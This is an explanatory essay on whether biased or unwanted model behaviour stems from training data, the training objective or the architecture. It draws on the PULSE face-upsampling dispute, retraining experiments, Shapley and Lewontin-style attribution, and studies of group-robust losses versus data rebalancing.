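# Attributing Unwanted Model Behavior to Data, Objectives or Architecture

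## What is in dispute when people blame the data?

A machine-learning model is a program that learns its behavior from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. Such models sometimes make more mistakes about one group of people than about another, agree with whatever a user tells them, or present made-up claims as fact. People usually attribute these problems to the examples the model learned from, the goal it was trained to pursue, or its design. Many AI researchers blame the examples and think a model only passes on flaws that were already in them. In June 2020, that view became the subject of a public argument over a tool called PULSE.

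### The PULSE dispute

PULSE, which researchers at Duke University built, turns a blurred photograph of a face into a sharp one. When a Twitter user gave it a pixelated but recognizable picture of Barack Obama, it produced a white man's face. Blurred pictures of the actress Lucy Liu and the congresswoman Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez also came out looking white, as The Verge reported in *What a machine learning tool that turns Obama white can (and can't)* (2020).

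A blurred picture does not hold enough information to recover the original face, because many different sharp faces shrink to the same few pixels. *PULSE* (Menon, Damian and colleagues, 2020) therefore looks for any realistic face that fits. It uses StyleGAN, a network that Nvidia researchers trained on portraits from the photo site Flickr, which turns a list of numbers (a code) into a face. PULSE picks a code at random, generates the face, shrinks it, measures how far the shrunken face is from the blurred input, and adjusts the code to reduce that gap. The gap is ‖DS(G(z)) − I‖, where z is the code, G the generator, DS the shrinking step and I the blurred input. This formula does not include the identity of the person in the photograph, so when the input is a blurred photo of Obama, a white man's face that shrinks to the same pixels scores as well as Obama's own.

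Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, responded to the picture by writing, "ML systems are biased when data is biased." He explained that the tool's training portraits were mainly of white people, and that the same system trained on a dataset from Senegal would make everyone look African. Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's AI ethics team, replied, "You can't just reduce harms to dataset bias." *Lessons from the PULSE Model and Discussion* (Kurenkov, 2020), published in The Gradient, records the exchange. Gebru pointed LeCun to a tutorial she had just given, whose message was that fairness is a matter of society as well as of datasets and mathematics, according to VentureBeat's *A deep learning pioneer's teachable moment on AI bias* (2020).

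The next day LeCun wrote that he had not meant data alone, and would have written "only" if he had. He listed five causes of societal bias in these systems: the data, the features (the input properties a designer chooses for the model), the architecture, the objective and how people deploy the system. He still held that the bias in PULSE clearly came from the data, and that data are the primary source of bias in most modern systems. The two now agreed that other causes exist but disagreed over how much they matter. Maxim Raginsky, another researcher in the thread, called LeCun's position on this a bold assertion in need of proof.

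### How a model is made

Developers first collect examples and, for many tasks, have people label them. They also choose an objective and an architecture. During training, a computer runs examples through the model, scores the results by the objective, and slightly adjusts the model's weights, its internal numbers, to improve the score. Language models such as the one behind ChatGPT are trained in two rounds. In pretraining, the model learns to predict large amounts of text. In post-training, developers teach it to act as an assistant, using example responses and judgments about which of two responses is better. Many developers then compress the model by removing some weights or storing weights less precisely, so that it runs on cheaper hardware. Finally, someone deploys the model.

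One organization rarely gathers the data, trains the model and releases the product. For PULSE, Nvidia researchers gathered the portraits and trained StyleGAN, the Duke team added the search, and a third party published the online demo that spread on Twitter. The Duke team trained no network, so they inherited whatever StyleGAN had learned from its portraits.

There are also choices at either end of the process that no dataset contains. Andrew Ng responded to the quarrel in *How "Unbiased" AI Can Lead to Biased Outcomes* by describing an imagined system that sets interest rates for payday loans. These loans can carry annual rates above 400 percent, and Black Americans use them disproportionately. Even with clean data and a model that treats every group alike, the system would do that community particular harm, and the fault would lie in the decision to build it.

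Four terms need fixed meanings, and a spam filter can illustrate them.

Training data are the examples a model learns from, including labels, preference pairs and text written by other models. For the filter, they are stored emails and the marks users put on them. The objective is the quantity that training tries to minimize or maximize. It might be the number of wrong verdicts, or it might treat blocking a doctor's email as ten times worse than letting a junk message through. The architecture is the fixed design of the network, which covers its layers, connections, size and way of reading input. One filter may read a message as an unordered collection of words, another as a sequence. The training procedure is everything else that turns data into weights, such as the optimizer (the rule for adjusting the weights), the stopping time, the order of the examples and the random seed. Two otherwise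 identical filters can behave differently because one trained for an hour and the other for a day.

These definitions matter because people classify the same step differently. LeCun's remedy was to equalize how often each category of example comes up during training. The programmer Alex Rubinsteyn replied that this, too, is an algorithmic choice. By the definitions above, he was right, because showing the existing portraits of Black people more often changes the training procedure and leaves the collection as it was, while adding new portraits from Senegal would change the training data. PULSE's search fits none of the four terms because it runs after training, each time somebody uses the tool, but it is a design choice and certainly not data.

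### Three claims in one sentence

"It's the data" can mean that the data caused this particular failure (the single-case claim), that data cause all failures of the kind (the universal claim), or that only the data need fixing (the remedy claim). LeCun moved between these claims within two days. This was natural, because his stated reason for posting was that people should know the cause of the problem so that they can fix it.

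The single-case claim about PULSE has good but partial support. Menon and colleagues looked for faults in their own search by varying the region of codes it covers and restarting it from many random points. Neither change seemed to make a difference. That left StyleGAN as the suspected cause, and they cited a count in which 72.6 percent of the faces it generated were white. But the artist Mario Klingemann used the same StyleGAN on the same blurred image of Obama and got a more varied set of faces by starting the search from different places. The Verge reported his suggestion that PULSE's way of selecting a face was at fault.

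Jalal, Karmalkar and colleagues (2021) ran a cleaner comparison in *Fairness for Image Generation with Uncertain Sensitive Attributes*, using cats and dogs instead of people. They trained a StyleGAN generator on a collection that was 80 percent dogs, reduced test pictures to 8 by 8 pixels, and used PULSE to sharpen them. PULSE turned 101 of 125 cats into dogs and 10 of 500 dogs into cats. When they trained the generator on 80 percent cats instead, PULSE turned 123 of 125 dogs into cats and 1 of 500 cats into a dog. This reversal matches LeCun's Senegal prediction on a smaller scale.

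They then kept the mostly-dog generator but replaced the search with posterior sampling, which picks at random among the pictures that could have produced the blur, in proportion to how probable each one is. This time, 70 of the 125 cats and 59 of the more numerous dogs came out wrong. A cat still fared worse than a dog, but much of the skew disappeared without any change to the data.

Suppose 80 percent of the animals in the data are dogs, and the blur is so heavy that a cat is only twice as likely as a dog to produce even the most cat-like blurred image. The probability that this image shows a dog is then 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.2 × 2), or two thirds. A method that always returns the most likely answer will therefore return a dog for every image, making the output 100 percent dogs. A method that samples according to the probabilities will return a cat for the most cat-like image one time in three.

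Results for human faces are similar but less clear. In *Benchmarking the Fairness of Image Upsampling Methods*, Laszkiewicz, Daunhawer and colleagues (2024) retrained PULSE and four other methods on two collections, one more than 80 percent white and one roughly balanced across seven racial categories. They used a classifier to check whether each sharpened face stayed in the same racial category as the original. PULSE got the category wrong 65 percent of the time after training on the skewed collection and 59 percent after training on the balanced one. Its errors were also more evenly spread after balanced training, with a score for unevenness falling from 0.34 to 0.12. But posterior sampling trained on the skewed collection did better on both measures than PULSE trained on the balanced one, with 33 percent errors and a score of 0.05. These comparisons call for caution because the balanced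 collection was also about four times as large, and the two methods use different generators as well as different ways of choosing a face.

So the data contributed a lot to PULSE's failure and largely determined which group it affected. The choice of method also contributed a lot, by influencing how severe the failure was.

Even if the data had explained everything about PULSE, the universal claim would not follow. It covers every other model as well, and one failure that comes or goes while the data stay the same is enough to refute it. The remedy claim would not follow either, because a problem can be corrected without changing its cause. Glasses correct short sight without changing the shape of the eye that causes it. In the experiment with cats and dogs, the data were imbalanced, and changing the search undid much of the effect.

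### The case for the data

The best argument for blaming the data is that generic networks don't use hand-designed features. LeCun said that most systems relied on such features until about 2013, and a designer's assumptions could enter through them. Modern networks learn their own features from raw pixels or text. He argued that choosing one kind of network over another does not by itself make the system favor people of a certain type. StyleGAN's code does not mention race, so if its output favors white faces over Black ones, the obvious source is the portraits it was trained on. The reversal between cats and dogs supports LeCun's argument on this point.

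In *The "it" in AI models is the dataset* (2023), James Betker, an engineer at OpenAI, reported that the many generative models he had trained over a year turned out strikingly similar. Given the same dataset, enough weights and enough training time, nearly every model arrived at the same point. Large image generators with quite different architectures produced the same pictures, and so did models that build an image piece by piece and models that refine it out of noise. Betker inferred that architecture, optimizer and hyperparameters (settings such as the size of each training step) do not determine a model's behavior: "It's determined by your dataset, nothing else." In his view, the rest affects only how efficiently computing power is used to approximate the dataset, so a name like ChatGPT or Claude really refers to a dataset.

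Betker's observation is that of an experienced practitioner and would explain a good deal, but it comes from a short blog post without measurements. It applies only to models that are large enough and trained for long enough, which excludes small, compressed and hastily trained ones. Two generators can also produce the same pictures overall and still differ on a group that makes up one percent of the data, and Betker does not report on groups. His list of things that do not matter also omits the objective. The models he compares all have objectives that reward imitating a dataset, so it is not very surprising that they end up imitating it. His comparison does not show whether the same holds for a model trained to win users' approval.

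### Hooker's reply

Sara Hooker, a machine-learning researcher then at Google, set out the opposing position in *Moving Beyond "Algorithmic Bias is a Data Problem"* (2021). She calls it a "surprisingly sticky belief" that a model merely reflects the bias in its dataset and adds no harm of its own. She argues that algorithms are not impartial and that some design choices are better than others. She accepts that data matter but rejects the claim that they are the only source of harm, and therefore the claim that fixing them is enough.

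According to one argument in *Fuck the Algorithm* (Stinson, 2025), a philosophical paper on bias, nobody in machine learning doubts that the choice of architecture, loss function or optimizer changes a model's accuracy on test data. Accuracy for a minority is accuracy on one part of that data, so it would be odd if these choices changed overall accuracy without changing accuracy on any part.

Hooker's examples include the length of training and differential privacy, a family of techniques that keep a model from revealing any one person's record. Both can change accuracy for groups that are rare in the data, and her own experiments suggest that compression can too. Her position answers LeCun's point about generic networks, because a rule that makes no reference to groups can still affect them unequally when they differ in size or in some trait that the rule responds to.

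Stinson gives an everyday example that involves no machine learning. In 2020, school boards around Toronto assigned children to online classes in alphabetical order, then ran short of teachers. Children whose surnames began with Z, the overwhelming majority of them Chinese-Canadian, waited two weeks longer for school to start. The list of names was complete and correct, so no correction to the data would have prevented the longer wait.

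Better data can be hard to get even where they would help. *Bias in the Machine*, a paper on AI ethics, highlights two conditions that Hooker sets for fixing a harm through data: developers must know beforehand which attributes, such as race or age, are tied to the harm, and those attributes must be labeled fully and reliably across the dataset. Developers can seldom meet both. Hooker argues that changing the design may cost less, though which remedy costs less does not show what caused the harm.

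Hooker and Betker disagree less than their slogans suggest. Hooker's examples are choices that take effect under limits, when training stops early, privacy noise obscures rare cases, or someone compresses the finished model. Betker writes about models with plenty of weights and training time. They still disagree about large, fully trained models, where Betker expects the design to stop mattering and Hooker gives no reason to think it will.

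## What would show that the data, the objective or the architecture is the cause?

An experiment could settle the disagreement between Hooker and Betker about large models. Researchers would train a large model twice on the same examples, changing one design choice the second time, and check whether the mistakes fall on different people. In this retraining test, a factor is a cause of a behavior if changing only that factor changes the behavior.

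Every such result is a comparison with an alternative, so it depends on which alternative is chosen. "The data caused the gap" means that some other data the developer could have used would have produced a smaller gap. Replacing a mostly white collection of portraits with a balanced one may change the gap a lot, while replacing it with another mostly white collection will probably change it little.

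### Retraining with one thing changed

It is hard to change only one factor at a time. In the face-sharpening comparison by Laszkiewicz and colleagues, for example, the size of the training dataset changed along with its balance. A larger dataset takes more training steps to go through once, so an experimenter can keep the number of steps or the number of passes the same, but not both. Comparing architectures poses a similar problem, because a new network often trains badly with the old network's settings, but tuning them again changes a second factor.

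Differences between models can also be due to chance. The random seed determines a network's starting weights and the order in which it sees its training examples. *Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (Yahia, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compared ten language models that differed only in their seeds. It used pairs of sentences, one expressing a stereotype and the other its opposite. Each model's score was the percentage of pairs in which it gave the stereotyped sentence a higher probability, so 50 percent means no preference. On one set of pairs, the ten models' overall scores lay within 3.94 points of one another, but their scores for stereotypes about physical appearance varied by 19.44 points. If a researcher trained one model on old data and one on new data and found a 15-point difference in that category, chance alone might explain it.

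To account for variation between random seeds, researchers can train several models under each condition and compare the averages. Most researchers cannot afford even one extra pretraining run for a large language model, so many use training-data attribution, which estimates the influence of examples, usually without retraining. Attribution results can also vary between seeds. In *Which Rollout Taught It That?*, Nautiyal (2026) tried to trace a deliberately planted behavior to the responses that had taught it and, after correcting for the responses' fluency, got different results from one seed to the next.

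### When two causes share one gap

Suppose a hospital trains a model to recognize skin cancer, and most of its photographs show light skin. The error rate is 20 points higher for patients with dark skin. The hospital tries two changes. It can balance the photographs, and it can replace the usual loss, which averages mistakes over all patients, with a worst-group loss, which concentrates on whichever group the model currently serves worst. It trains models under all four combinations, with these invented results for the gap in error rates:

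| | Average loss | Worst-group loss |
|---|---|---|
| Skewed data | 20 points | 6 points |
| Balanced data | 4 points | 3 points |

Balancing the data removes 16 points of the gap if the hospital uses the average loss, but only 3 if it already uses the worst-group loss. Switching to the worst-group loss removes 14 points with skewed data and 1 point with balanced data. Each change passes the retraining test, so both the data and the loss are causes of the original gap. Their separate effects add up to 30 points, which is more than the whole gap, but making both changes removes only 17 because they mostly remove the same errors.

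Two teams could therefore reach opposite conclusions without either making a mistake, because each has seen only one row or column of the table. A team that starts from balanced data will find that the loss hardly matters, while one that starts from the worst-group loss will find that the data hardly matter.

The small effects are also the hardest to confirm. If the gap varies between seeds with a standard deviation of 2 points, and the hospital trains five models per combination, the difference between two averages has a standard error of 2 × √(2/5), or about 1.3 points. An effect of 16 points is far larger than that, but an effect of 1 point could easily be noise. The hospital would need 32 models per combination to bring the standard error down to half a point.

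People who want a single number for each cause often use the Shapley value, a rule that the economist Lloyd Shapley devised for dividing the proceeds of a joint effort. It is the average effect of each change over every order in which the changes could be made. If the hospital changes the data first, the data account for 16 points and the loss for the remaining 1. In the other order, the loss accounts for 14 and the data for 3. The averages are 9.5 points for the data and 7.5 for the loss, which add up to 17.

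The rule is a reasonable way to share credit because it treats both causes alike and assigns all of the credit. But it is still a convention. Balancing this hospital's data would shrink the gap by 16 points or by 3, depending on the loss, not by 9.5.

Geneticists debated how to divide responsibility among causes long before machine-learning researchers did. In the early 1970s, some psychologists divided differences in human traits into a share due to genes and a share due to environment. Richard Lewontin's *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes* (1974, reprinted in 2006) explains why such shares shouldn't be read as measures of cause. If two men each lay bricks, we can measure how much of the wall each man built by counting his bricks. But if one of them only makes mortar while the other does all the bricklaying, comparing the amount of mortar with the amount of brick would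 not show how much of the wall each man built.

Researchers usually respond by asking instead how much of the variation between individuals goes with variation in each factor. Lewontin objected that the answer depends on which conditions are common. In the hospital example, if nine in ten hospitals use the average loss, balancing the data will remove 0.9 × 16 + 0.1 × 3 = 14.7 points on average. If nine in ten use the worst-group loss, the same calculation gives 4.3 points. The models work the same way in both cases, and only the share of hospitals using each loss differs. Shapley's equal weights are one choice among many. *Diversity and its causes*, a later discussion of Lewontin's work, asks whether the standard mix of conditions should be a uniform one, the one found in the population, or one that suits the researcher's interests.

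A factor that never varies gets no share of the variation, however much it matters, so Betker's comparison of models could not reveal an effect of the objective. Lewontin also pointed out that a trait can be fully heritable in one population and still be altered by a simple change of environment, which is why doctors can treat some inborn diseases. Likewise, even if the data accounted for all of the variation, a new loss might still remove the gap.

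Lewontin allowed one exception. The shares do describe causes if each factor has the same effect regardless of the other. Suppose the four gaps in the table, read left to right and top to bottom, had been 20, 12, 15 and 7 points. Balancing the data would then always remove 5 points and changing the loss always 8, so no convention would be needed. Researchers can only find out whether the effects are independent in this way by filling in the whole table.

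Studies seldom isolate the cause of a behavior, but Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) came close in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*. They studied where language models get cognitive biases such as the framing effect, in which a treatment seems better when described as having 90 percent survival than when described as having 10 percent mortality. They trained two pretrained models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, separately on each of two collections of instructions and responses, with three seeds per combination, and scored every resulting model on 32 biases. Models with the same pretraining had more similar scores than models with the same instruction data. On a measure of grouping where 1 means perfectly separate clusters, grouping by pretrained model scored 0.104 and grouping by instruction data scored 0.028.

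Both numbers are low, so the models did not separate into sharply distinct groups. A more important problem for identifying the cause is that the two pretrained models differ in architecture as well as in the text they learned from. The experiment therefore shows that the combination of pretraining data and model design outweighed the instruction data, but not which part of that combination was responsible. Itzhak and colleagues say that pretraining the same model on different texts would have been prohibitively expensive.

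Yahia and colleagues came closer to this by using 25 models whose developers had varied only the pretraining data. One data recipe kept only the tenth of documents that a quality filter ranked highest. This raised the stereotype score by 3.70 points on one collection of web text and lowered it by 1.85 on another. If the result holds up, the effect of filtering depends on the data being filtered. But the comparison uses one seed per recipe, and changing the seed alone produced a spread of 3.94 points on the same test in somewhat smaller models.

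### Why data never decide alone

No experiment is needed to show that training data alone cannot determine how a model responds to an input it was not trained on.

*The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021) gives an example with bowls of oatmeal. Each bowl is hot or cold, bright or dull, and smelly or not, so there are eight kinds. Suppose you have tried six kinds and all tasted bad. The other two might both be bad, both be good, or be one of each, which can happen in two ways. All four possibilities fit what you have tasted. A learner that predicts how the last two taste has to pick one of these possibilities, but the six tastings don't determine which one is right.

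In 1980, the computer scientist Tom Mitchell defined "bias" as whatever makes a learner pick one generalization over another when both fit the examples. Gordon and desJardins quote and broaden his definition. Researchers now usually say "inductive bias", which avoids confusion with prejudice. A learner that predicts two more bad bowls has a different inductive bias from one that expects better ones.

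The no-free-lunch theorems, which David Wolpert and others published in the 1990s, rest on counting possibilities like these. Whatever a learner predicts about the last two bowls, it is right about both in one of the four possible cases, right about one in two cases, and wrong about both in one. If all four cases are equally likely, every learner has an expected error of one half. Wolpert concluded that all learning algorithms are equivalent on average. If so, choosing the method that did best on held-back data would be no more reasonable than choosing the one that did worst.

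Sterkenburg and Grünwald accept the mathematics but reject this conclusion. Treating every possible world as equally likely amounts to assuming that learning is impossible, since six bad bowls would then carry no information about a seventh. People have no reason to assume that. The world seems to have regularities, and a learner whose inductive bias suits them will do better than one whose bias does not. Scientists' trust in held-back data is itself an example of an inductive bias. *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020) points out that this preference must correspond to some assumption about which worlds are likely.

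The theorems still show that no method learns from data alone, which refutes the view that design contributes nothing, but they don't show how much it contributes. Imagine a classifier trained on a million labeled photographs that cover every group well. A new photograph will closely resemble many old ones, and most sensible designs will give it the same label. Each design has an inductive bias, but swapping one for another changes almost nothing. If the collection contains only forty photographs of some group, the labels that different designs give to new members of that group may differ far more. LeCun and Hooker could both accept the theorems and still disagree about which situation is typical. The theorems also don't show whether the inductive bias comes from the architecture, the objective or the training procedure.

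### Splitting a disparity by its remedy

A developer who has found a disparity may care less about how much each cause contributed than about what to do next. *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?* (Chen, Johansson and Sontag, 2018) splits the gap between two groups into parts that need different fixes. The paper uses three terms from statistics, including "bias" in yet another sense.

Noise is the error that even the best possible predictor would make with the available inputs. Two patients with identical records may have different outcomes, and no model can tell them apart. Bias is the error that a learning method makes consistently, whichever sample of people it happens to learn from, because its typical prediction differs from the best possible one. Variance is the error that comes from the particular sample, and it shows up as predictions that change when the developer draws a new one.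 For each group, the average error is the sum of the three, once they are suitably weighted. With N, B and V for noise, bias and variance, and 0 and 1 for the groups, the gap is

|(N₀ − N₁) + (B₀ − B₁) + (V₀ − V₁)|.

If the groups differ mainly in noise, the developer should measure something new about people, because neither data on more people nor a better model will help. A difference in bias suggests that the model is too rigid to fit both groups, as when a straight line fits one group's pattern but misses the other's curve. A difference in variance often means that one group has too few examples, and collecting more of them should help. These differences can also cancel, so the gap between groups may be small even when there are two large problems.

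Chen and colleagues prove that a model's error rate on each group has a minimum that only new inputs can lower. If that minimum is 10 percent for one group and 6 percent for the other, equalizing the error rates requires making the best possible predictor worse for the second group. They think this is hard to justify in medicine, where a less accurate prediction can lead to a death.

Chen and colleagues used census records to predict whether people earned more than $50,000 a year. When they increased the training set from 1,000 people to 10,000, the gap between men and women in the share of high earners the model missed fell by 40 percent. By extending the trend, they estimated that a gap of about 4 percentage points would remain with unlimited data of the same kind, so sample size explained only part of the disparity. Among managers and executives, the model missed 41 percent of the high-earning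 women and 16 percent of the high-earning men, perhaps because the recorded variables explain men's salaries in these jobs better. The researchers suggest dividing managerial jobs into finer categories, which would add information about each person.

A second experiment, which predicted deaths in intensive care from doctors' and nurses' notes, suggests that the largest group doesn't always get the most accurate predictions. Hispanic patients had the lowest error, though they made up only 3.4 percent of the data and white patients made up 71 percent. For book reviews, by contrast, the model predicted ratings less accurately when the author was a woman, and the trend suggested that more reviews of books by the less represented gender might remove the gap completely.

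Dividing error into noise, variance and bias is not the same as dividing its causes into data and design. Variance is high when a flexible model is trained on a small sample, so a developer can lower it with more examples or a simpler model. As in the hospital example, both the data and the model contribute to the gap. Bias can come from the architecture, the objective or a correction applied after training. A developer can use the decomposition to pick promising repairs, but must retrain the model to find out whether they work.

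This measure also treats the recorded outcomes as correct. Chen and colleagues explicitly set aside the possibility that past discrimination has distorted the labels. If supervisors underrate women, a model that reproduces their ratings equally accurately for both sexes will show no gap by this measure but still underrate women.

### Splitting it by the designer's choices

*Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2019) is about American discrimination law, where a court may need to know why an employer's algorithm ranks one group below another. Kleinberg and colleagues trace the difference to three choices: which outcome to predict, which inputs to use, and how to train the algorithm.

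A police department that wants good officers has to decide what "good" means. If it trains a model to predict arrests, it will recruit people who make arrests, and it may pass over those who get along with the neighborhood. Missing inputs can also do harm. A model that is given the high school each applicant attended, but not how well they did there, cannot identify a strong student from a weak school. Harm can also come from careless training or from the selection of people the model learns from.

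An appendix turns this into a sum. Let D stand for the difference between two groups' averages. Suppose that applicants from one group would be 2 points more productive on average, perhaps because they went to better schools. The employer measures productivity by supervisors' ratings, which widen the difference to 7. The best prediction of those ratings from the application form would give a difference of 8, and the model that the employer actually trains gives 11. The full difference is then

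11 = 2 + (7 − 2) + (8 − 7) + (11 − 8).

The choice of outcome added 5 points, the choice of inputs added 1, and the training added 3. Kleinberg and colleagues call the remaining 2 points structural disadvantage, meaning a difference that existed before anyone built the algorithm.

The shares always add up to the total difference, because each intermediate number is added once and subtracted once, but their sizes depend on the order of the steps. If the employer had first cut the inputs down to the application form and then switched to supervisors' ratings, the two choices could have received different shares, even though the model and the final difference would be the same. In the hospital example, too, a calculation in a fixed order would attribute either 16 points or 3 to the data, depending on which change came first. The Shapley value averages over the orders, while Kleinberg and colleagues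 use the one in which a designer makes the choices. That order is convenient for a court, but it is still a convention.

Their approach has the practical advantage of allowing the retraining test to be used in court cases, which is impossible with a human manager. If an employer has to keep its training data and a record of its choices, an outside auditor can rerun the training to see whether a competent attempt produces a noticeably better model. The auditor can also retrain the model on a different outcome.

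Kleinberg and colleagues regard all three choices as decisions by the people who build the algorithm. The outcome is a column of labels, the inputs are the other columns, and the people selected are the rows, so most of what Kleinberg and colleagues call design is training data by the definitions in the previous section. A fault in the data can still result from someone's decision, because people choose the data. Their paper and LeCun's posts can therefore describe the same fault in opposite terms without disagreeing about any fact.

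### Labels, ratings and text from other models

A well-known American health-care algorithm was supposed to find patients who needed extra care, but it used the cost of their past care as a stand-in for need. It favored white patients over Black patients, and fewer Black patients got the support they needed. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (Baumann, 2025) calls the use of costs a flawed design choice, while *A survey on bias in machine learning research* (Mikołajczyk-Bareła and Grochowski, 2023) lists stand-ins of this kind under data collection.

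The retraining test keeps the same patients, network and loss, but replaces the cost labels with a measure of illness. If the disparity shrinks, the costs were a cause. Under the definitions used here, this experiment changes the training data, since labels belong to the data and the loss still measures the distance between prediction and label. Someone who calls it a change of objective will expect the same result, so the classification matters less.

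Ratings are more complicated because they have two roles. Developers often train a separate network, the reward model, to predict which of two responses people will prefer, and then train the assistant to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. The ratings are training data for the reward model, and the reward model's score is the objective for the assistant. If the raters like flattery, replacing those raters will change both the data and the objective.

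A reward model can favor flattery more than the raters it learned from. Suppose raters choose the flattering response 55 percent of the time, but the reward model gives it the higher score 80 percent of the time. The raters' taste explains some of the assistant's flattery, and the reward model has added more. A developer could keep every rating, train the reward model differently and see whether the extra flattery disappears. If it did, that would implicate the objective, even though the reward model learned from people's ratings.

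When a student model learns from text written by a teacher model, the student's training data depends partly on the teacher's objective and architecture. Suppose the student picks up the teacher's habit of inventing references. Training a new student on human writing instead would test whether the teacher's text is a cause. Retraining the teacher with a different objective, then training a new student on its new text, would test whether the teacher's objective is an earlier cause. Both changes could remove the habit, because the teacher's objective can affect the student through the text.

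Similar chains occur across the stages of a single model's training. *Who Gets Credit or Blame?* (2025) offers a method for estimating how a model would have behaved if one stage had gone differently. The paper warns against treating these estimates as definitive evidence of anyone's fault, because a stage may reflect many earlier choices about collecting and labeling data.

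## Can the objective create a disparity that the data do not force?

Suppose a dataset covers a hundred people, of whom ninety have a value of 0 and ten have a value of 1. Every value is correct, and the proportions match the population. The model predicts the same number, θ, for everybody, and the developer chooses only the loss.

The average squared loss is 0.9θ² + 0.1(1 − θ)², which is lowest at θ = 0.1, the mean. The average absolute loss is 0.9θ + 0.1(1 − θ), or 0.1 + 0.8θ, which is lowest at θ = 0, the median. A developer could also minimize the larger of the two groups' squared errors, θ² and (1 − θ)², which gives θ = 0.5, where the two are equal.

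| Loss | Model's answer | Distance from truth for the ninety | Distance from truth for the ten | Average distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.18 |
| Absolute | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.10 |
| Worst group's squared error | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 |

The data are the same in every row, but the gap between the groups ranges from 0 to 1. Closing the gap here makes the average distance five times what it is under absolute loss.

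The choice of loss matters here only because the model cannot fit everybody. If it had an input that separated the ninety from the ten, it could answer 0 for one group and 1 for the other, and all three losses would fall to zero. The proportions in the data matter too. With fifty people in each group, squared loss would also give 0.5. Absolute loss would then rate every number from 0 to 1 as equally good, and one extra person in either group would move the answer to that group's value. Balancing the data therefore removes the disparity under squared loss, but not reliably under absolute loss.

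### Training for the worst-off group

Most developers minimize the average loss, a method known as empirical risk minimization. If L_g is the average loss on group g, which has n_g of the n examples, the objective is

Σ (n_g / n) L_g.

A group that makes up one percent of the data therefore gets one percent of the weight. Distributionally robust optimization (DRO) instead minimizes the worst loss over a range of possible populations. In its simplest form, group DRO, the objective is

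max_g L_g.

During training, the algorithm keeps a weight for each group, raises the weights of groups with high loss, and adjusts the model mostly to reduce loss on the groups with high weights.

In *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018) designed a training objective for developers who don't know which group anyone belongs to. Training minimizes the average of max(0, ℓ − η)², where ℓ is the loss on one example and η is a threshold. Examples with loss below η contribute nothing, and the squaring gives extra weight to the people the model serves worst.

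The paper is about services that retrain on their own users' data. People who get poor results leave, so the next dataset contains fewer people like them. In a simulation, two groups started out equal in size and well served, and users left in proportion to the errors they encountered. Under the average loss, small random differences grew, and in most runs one group rapidly lost accuracy after about 300 rounds. Under the robust loss, its accuracy held at about 80 percent. Anyone who inspected the average-loss system at round 500 would have found almost no data on that group and might well have blamed the data, even though the data had started out balanced and the choice of loss had helped drive those users away.

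Hashimoto and colleagues also tested a text-autocomplete system with crowd workers, who used it to retype tweets in African-American or Standard American English. For the African-American English tweets, the robust loss raised median satisfaction from 3.7 to 4.0 out of 5, and the share of users who stayed from 0.7 to 0.85. Both measures fell slightly for the Standard American English tweets. The evidence is only suggestive, because the researchers simulated the later rounds from one survey per worker, and the workers copied assigned tweets instead of writing their own.

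Sagawa, Koh and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, applied group DRO to networks large enough to memorize their training data. They used three tasks, each with a misleading shortcut:

- Waterbirds asks whether a bird is a waterbird or a landbird. Waterbirds usually appear against water, and only 56 of the 4,795 training pictures show one on land.
- CelebA asks whether a celebrity has blond or dark hair. Only 1,387 of the 162,770 training photographs show blond men.
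- MultiNLI asks whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Words such as "never" are common in contradictions, and only 1,521 of the 206,175 training pairs contain such a word in a sentence that does follow.

At standard settings, group DRO raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 60.0 to 76.9 percent, but it had no effect on CelebA and added less than a point on MultiNLI. The networks had fitted nearly every training example, so the average training loss and the worst group's training loss were both close to zero. The two objectives therefore no longer conflicted, as with the model that could tell the ninety from the ten. However, the network that had memorized the training photographs of blond men still could not reliably recognize new ones.

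Sagawa and colleagues then added a much stronger penalty on large weights, which kept the networks from fitting the training data perfectly. These are the worst-group accuracies on CelebA:

| | Average loss | Worst-group loss |
|---|---|---|
| Standard penalty | 41.1% | 41.1% |
| Strong penalty | 37.8% | 86.7% |

Overall accuracy was between 93.5 and 95.8 percent in all four cases. In the invented hospital example, two changes removed mostly the same errors. Here neither change helps alone, but together they add almost 46 points. A team that tried the new loss only at standard settings would have concluded that it made no difference. The penalty is also a term in the quantity that training minimizes, so both changes alter the objective.

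Group DRO needs to know each example's group, and these group labels could be considered extra data. That is a fair objection to the comparison between columns, but it doesn't apply within the right-hand column, where both models used the same group labels and differed by 45.6 points.

### Rebalancing instead

A stronger reply is that rebalancing the data works almost as well. Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021), in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, compared the methods on the same three tasks and a fourth, detecting toxic online comments. They tried 50 random combinations of settings for each method and ran each combination five times. Worst-group accuracy, averaged over the four tasks, was 73.5 percent for training on the average loss and 80.5 percent for group DRO. Discarding examples until all groups were the same size gave 78.8 percent, and sampling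 each group equally often gave 78.4 percent.

Making the groups in CelebA equal in size means keeping about 5,500 photographs, or 3 percent of the collection. The model trained on this subset still reached 85.6 percent accuracy on its worst group, compared with 86.9 percent for group DRO. Idrissi and colleagues therefore question the common advice to collect more data.

Under the definitions used here, discarding examples changes the training data, showing some examples more often changes the training procedure, and group DRO changes the objective. On average, the three methods' results were within about two points of one another.

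MultiNLI was the exception, with 78.0 percent for group DRO and 69.6 percent for the best rebalancing method. Idrissi and colleagues suspect that its shortcut is too mild. Words like "never" help with only a small share of the pairs, so balancing the groups discards a lot of useful data to remove a weak pattern.

Idrissi and colleagues also achieved much higher worst-group accuracy with the average loss than Sagawa and colleagues had. On CelebA it reached 79.7 percent, compared with 47.8 for the earlier team's own tuned version. The later search covered more settings, including the learning rate and batch size, so a good part of the advantage once credited to the robust loss probably came from an undertuned baseline. The rule for choosing the final model mattered more than the choice between the two losses, which were only 7 points apart. When Idrissi and colleagues picked settings by average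 accuracy instead of worst-group accuracy, worst-group accuracy fell by 15.6 points under the average loss and 14.9 under group DRO.

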